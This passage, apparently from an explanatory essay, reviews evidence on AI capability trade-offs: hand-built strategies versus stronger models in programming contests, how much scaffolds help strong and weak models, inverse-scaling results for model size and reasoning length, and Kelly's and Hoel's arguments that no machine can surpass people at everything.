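On Codeforces, a programming contest website with chess-like ratings, o1 reached 1673. The extra practice raised this to 1807, and the hand-built strategy raised it to 2214, a gain about three times as large. The later model o3 had much more reinforcement learning but no strategy written specially for programming, and it reached 2724. On the 2024 IOI problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 scored 396, with a gold medal at about 360. OpenAI reports that o3 had worked out some of the tricks for itself, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the results of its faster one.

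Evidence of this kind can't show whether hand-built expertise and a stronger model are complements or substitutes. We would need to know how much the full strategy would add to o3, which OpenAI didn't report. o3 also had some help, since OpenAI had it write 1,024 programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. OpenAI tested o1-ioi only on programming, so we don't know whether its extra practice harmed other skills.

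Human-designed strategies were still useful after o3. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a method close to o1-ioi's with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters anyone can download. Their system wrote many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each in turn. It reached the gold medal standard at the 2025 IOI, which they say no open-weight model had done before.

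### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model. It controls what the model sees, gives it tools, keeps notes for it and calls it again when a step fails. If scaffolds help weak models more than strong ones, scaffolding and ability are substitutes.

*AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found this pattern when strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. The best scaffold raised a weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912, close to the 0.939 it reached with a scaffold based on human ideas. Stronger models gained less from scaffolds.

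Part of this is a ceiling effect. That scaffold multiplied the odds of success by nearly 11. The same multiplier would raise a score of 0.90 only to 0.99, a gain of 0.09 instead of 0.42. But the researchers also found that scaffolding could make a strong model fail at things it already did correctly. If a scaffold improves a weak model and harms a strong one, scaffolding and model ability are substitutes on any scale.

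Other comparisons also depend on the scale of measurement. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The better scaffold raised both models' scores by 34 percentage points, but it multiplied the odds of success by 4.1 for Claude and by 6.2 for GPT-5, the weaker of the two. Different teams built the scaffolds, so we can't tell which features made the difference.

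*Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. On one measure of success, models with higher average scores tended to have scores that varied less from scaffold to scaffold (rank correlation −0.73). On another measure, there was little relationship (+0.16). With only ten models, neither correlation is precise.

Choosing a better model usually matters more than choosing a better scaffold. An analysis in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found a gap of 0.451 points between the best and worst models, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 0.087 between the best and worst scaffolds. But the analysis assumes that each scaffold adds the same amount to every model, so it can't detect whether particular models and scaffolds are complements or substitutes. Starace specified an analysis in advance and tested five models in three scaffolds on a set of tasks called GAIA. According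 to *Mingbird* (2026), changing the scaffold moved a single model's score by up to 28 points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) adds that the effect of a scaffold differed significantly between models, so the best scaffold for one wasn't necessarily the best for another.

Strong models can now do a lot with little help. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding systems, notes that a deliberately minimal scaffold reaches about 74% on SWE-bench Verified with a leading model. It also describes a system that automatically improves its own scaffold, in which long-term memory added 5.6 points and tools added 3.3, but written instructions to the model lowered the score by 2.3. This suggests that strong models need less instruction on how to work but still benefit from things they can't supply themselves, such as a record of their earlier work.

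In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers paired a model with a scaffold that let it go back and revise earlier steps, then trained a second model of the same size on records of the pair at work. They prove that, under standard assumptions about what such models can compute, a model may be able to carry out every step of a scaffold's procedure and still be unable to represent the whole procedure. Training a model to do everything that its scaffold does may therefore fail, though a larger model, or one that reasons for longer before it answers, might succeed. o3 probably had both more training and more reasoning steps than the systems it beat, so its success with its own tricks doesn't contradict this result.

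### When bigger models do worse

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on a few tasks, which researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest with a top prize of $100,000 for finding such tasks.

In one task, the model sees several solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, and then judges a bet whose result is misleading. For example, Colin pays £10 for a one-in-ten chance of winning £500, and loses. He was still right to buy the ticket, because it was worth £50 on average, but a model that has learned to judge by the result will say he was wrong. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models began near chance on this task and fell below it once their training had taken about 10²² arithmetic operations. Larger models may be better at picking up patterns in the examples, and the easiest pattern here is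 to judge a bet by its result, which gives the wrong answer in cases like Colin's.

Many of these reversals didn't last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested still larger models on eleven of the prize tasks, and performance rose again on six. With one suitable worked example in the prompt, performance didn't fall steadily with size on any of the eleven. When the prompt also asked for intermediate reasoning, larger models did better on many of the tasks.

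Smaller models do sometimes beat larger ones on ordinary tests, though. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, tested 19 models that can read images, from four families, on more than 29,000 questions. They compared each model with the smaller members of its family on every type of question, and counted a reversal when there were at least 20 questions of that type and the smaller model got at least five more right. They found 375 reversals in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%.

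Some of these must be luck, since only 133 of the 375 would be significant at the usual 5% level even if each were the only comparison. Others are too large to be luck. On jigsaw questions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%. There were 45 questions that only the smaller model got right and 9 that only the larger one got right. If the two were equally good, a split this favourable to the smaller model would happen about once in three million tries.

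The larger model in that comparison is a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so in one sense it is the smaller of the two. But 193 of the reversals are between models that use all their parameters at once. In the Molmo family, for example, the 4-billion-parameter model beat the 8-billion one on jigsaws, 79% to 59%.

Most of the curves rise and fall as the models get larger instead of steadily falling, and the same kinds of question tend to cause trouble in several families. The models in a family may differ in their training data or in how they process images, so size isn't necessarily the cause. Saxena and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning to isolate the effect of size, so the results don't show the models at their best.

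### When longer reasoning does worse

A model can also do worse when it reasons for longer. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, tested reasoning models on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize and found that longer reasoning did little harm. They then designed their own tasks. In one, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant probability statements, and has to say how many fruits it has, which is always two.

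With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. It seemed to try to use every number in the question. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable, and it improved with longer reasoning on a version with irrelevant computer code.

Gema and colleagues also let each model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to every question and compared the short answers with the long ones. When a question had five distractions, DeepSeek R1's shortest answers were right 70% of the time and its longest 30% of the time. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors, because a model may reason for longer when it is already confused. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes a suggestion that models give short answers when they start on the right path,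 and long ones when they start on a wrong path and try to recover. R1's accuracy didn't fall this steeply when the researchers set the amount of reasoning themselves. Similarly, o3-mini solved more logic puzzles on its higher reasoning settings, even though its longer answers to a given puzzle were less accurate than its shorter ones.

More recent evidence suggests that these failures are exceptions. *Measuring the Professional Educational Competence of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B on 20 groups of teaching-related tasks, with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning helped in 18 of them. The other two tested judgment about how to teach rather than knowledge of the subject.

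None of these reversals shows that a model had to give up one skill to gain another. The jigsaw results compare separate models, and a user can turn a model's reasoning down for an easy question and up for a hard one.

### Do the limits of evolved minds apply to machines?

Kevin Kelly and Erik Hoel both argued in 2017 that machines can't become better than people at everything. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium, Kelly compares a general mind to a Swiss army knife, which does many things fairly well and none very well. He says the same rule applies to everything made or born: "You can only have tradeoffs." Similarly, he notes that machines as a group have surpassed human strength and speed, but no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

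In The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*, Hoel, who trained as a neuroscientist, argues that nobody could build a mind that is better than everything else at every problem, because adapting a brain or a network to one task handicaps it at others. He compares such a mind to an organism that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now, which we can define but not build. It would have to be hardier than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He doesn't base his argument on the no-free-lunch theorems, because he accepts that they count every possible problem equally. As evidence he cites how hard it is to get a network trained on one task to do another, and a study in which no simple game-playing program did well across a range of computer games.

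The training experiments suggest that specialising a model often harms its other skills but doesn't have to, which is a weaker claim than Hoel's. The small models trained on maths got worse at other skills, but the copy that Huan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning got better at maths and at everything else they tested.

Being better than people at everything doesn't require being the best at everything. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply to Kelly, illustrates this with baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing and hitting, which are separate skills, yet every professional centre fielder is far better than the essay's author at all of them. A reader of Hoel's essay adds that there may be a boundary beyond which every gain in one skill requires a loss in another, and that humans could be far from reaching it. Hoel's creature fails because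 it has to beat every specialist at once, which is much harder than beating a mediocre generalist like a human.

The main reply to both men is that people can increase a machine's capacity. Fu and colleagues specialised an 11-billion-parameter model in maths, and it scored 27%. The model that generated its training data, which had at least 175 billion parameters and no such specialisation, scored 63% in maths and also did far better on the general tasks. But a specialised model can still beat a much larger general one. After specialisation, their 760-million-parameter model scored 20% in maths, while LaMDA, a general model about 180 times larger, scored 15%.

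Kelly could answer that a specialist with the larger budget would do better still, and he may be right. If so, a company with a fixed amount of computing power should get the best maths model by training only for maths. That isn't certain, though, because what a model learns from other subjects might improve its maths.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* adds that some of a machine's trade-offs could be temporary. If a good memory interferes with creative thinking, a person can't temporarily switch off her memory, but an artificial system might be able to turn its parts on and off to suit the task. A general system can also use specialized software. For example, o3 can write and run a program to do long calculations. Hoel's list of things that no single network could do includes playing perfect Go and quickly factoring immense numbers, but a general model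 with access to other software wouldn't have to store either skill itself. If we count the software as part of the machine, we also have to count the resources it uses, but the skills still compete much less for the model's own capacity.

A larger budget doesn't remove every limit. Kelly notes that a computation that is possible in principle may take too long to be useful. A reader of the same reply to Kelly and Hoel points out that mathematicians have proved minimum costs for some tasks. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs, for example, takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, whatever the method. But such limits apply to people too, and they don't imply that machines will get stuck near the human level. The reader of Hoel's essay compares this to speed, which can't exceed the speed of light but can still far exceed what a person can reach.

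In a note he later added to his essay, Hoel still thinks that true superintelligence is impossible, but he accepts that single systems now do well at many tasks without the separate modules he had expected. He also thinks he will live to see general AI equivalent to a human.
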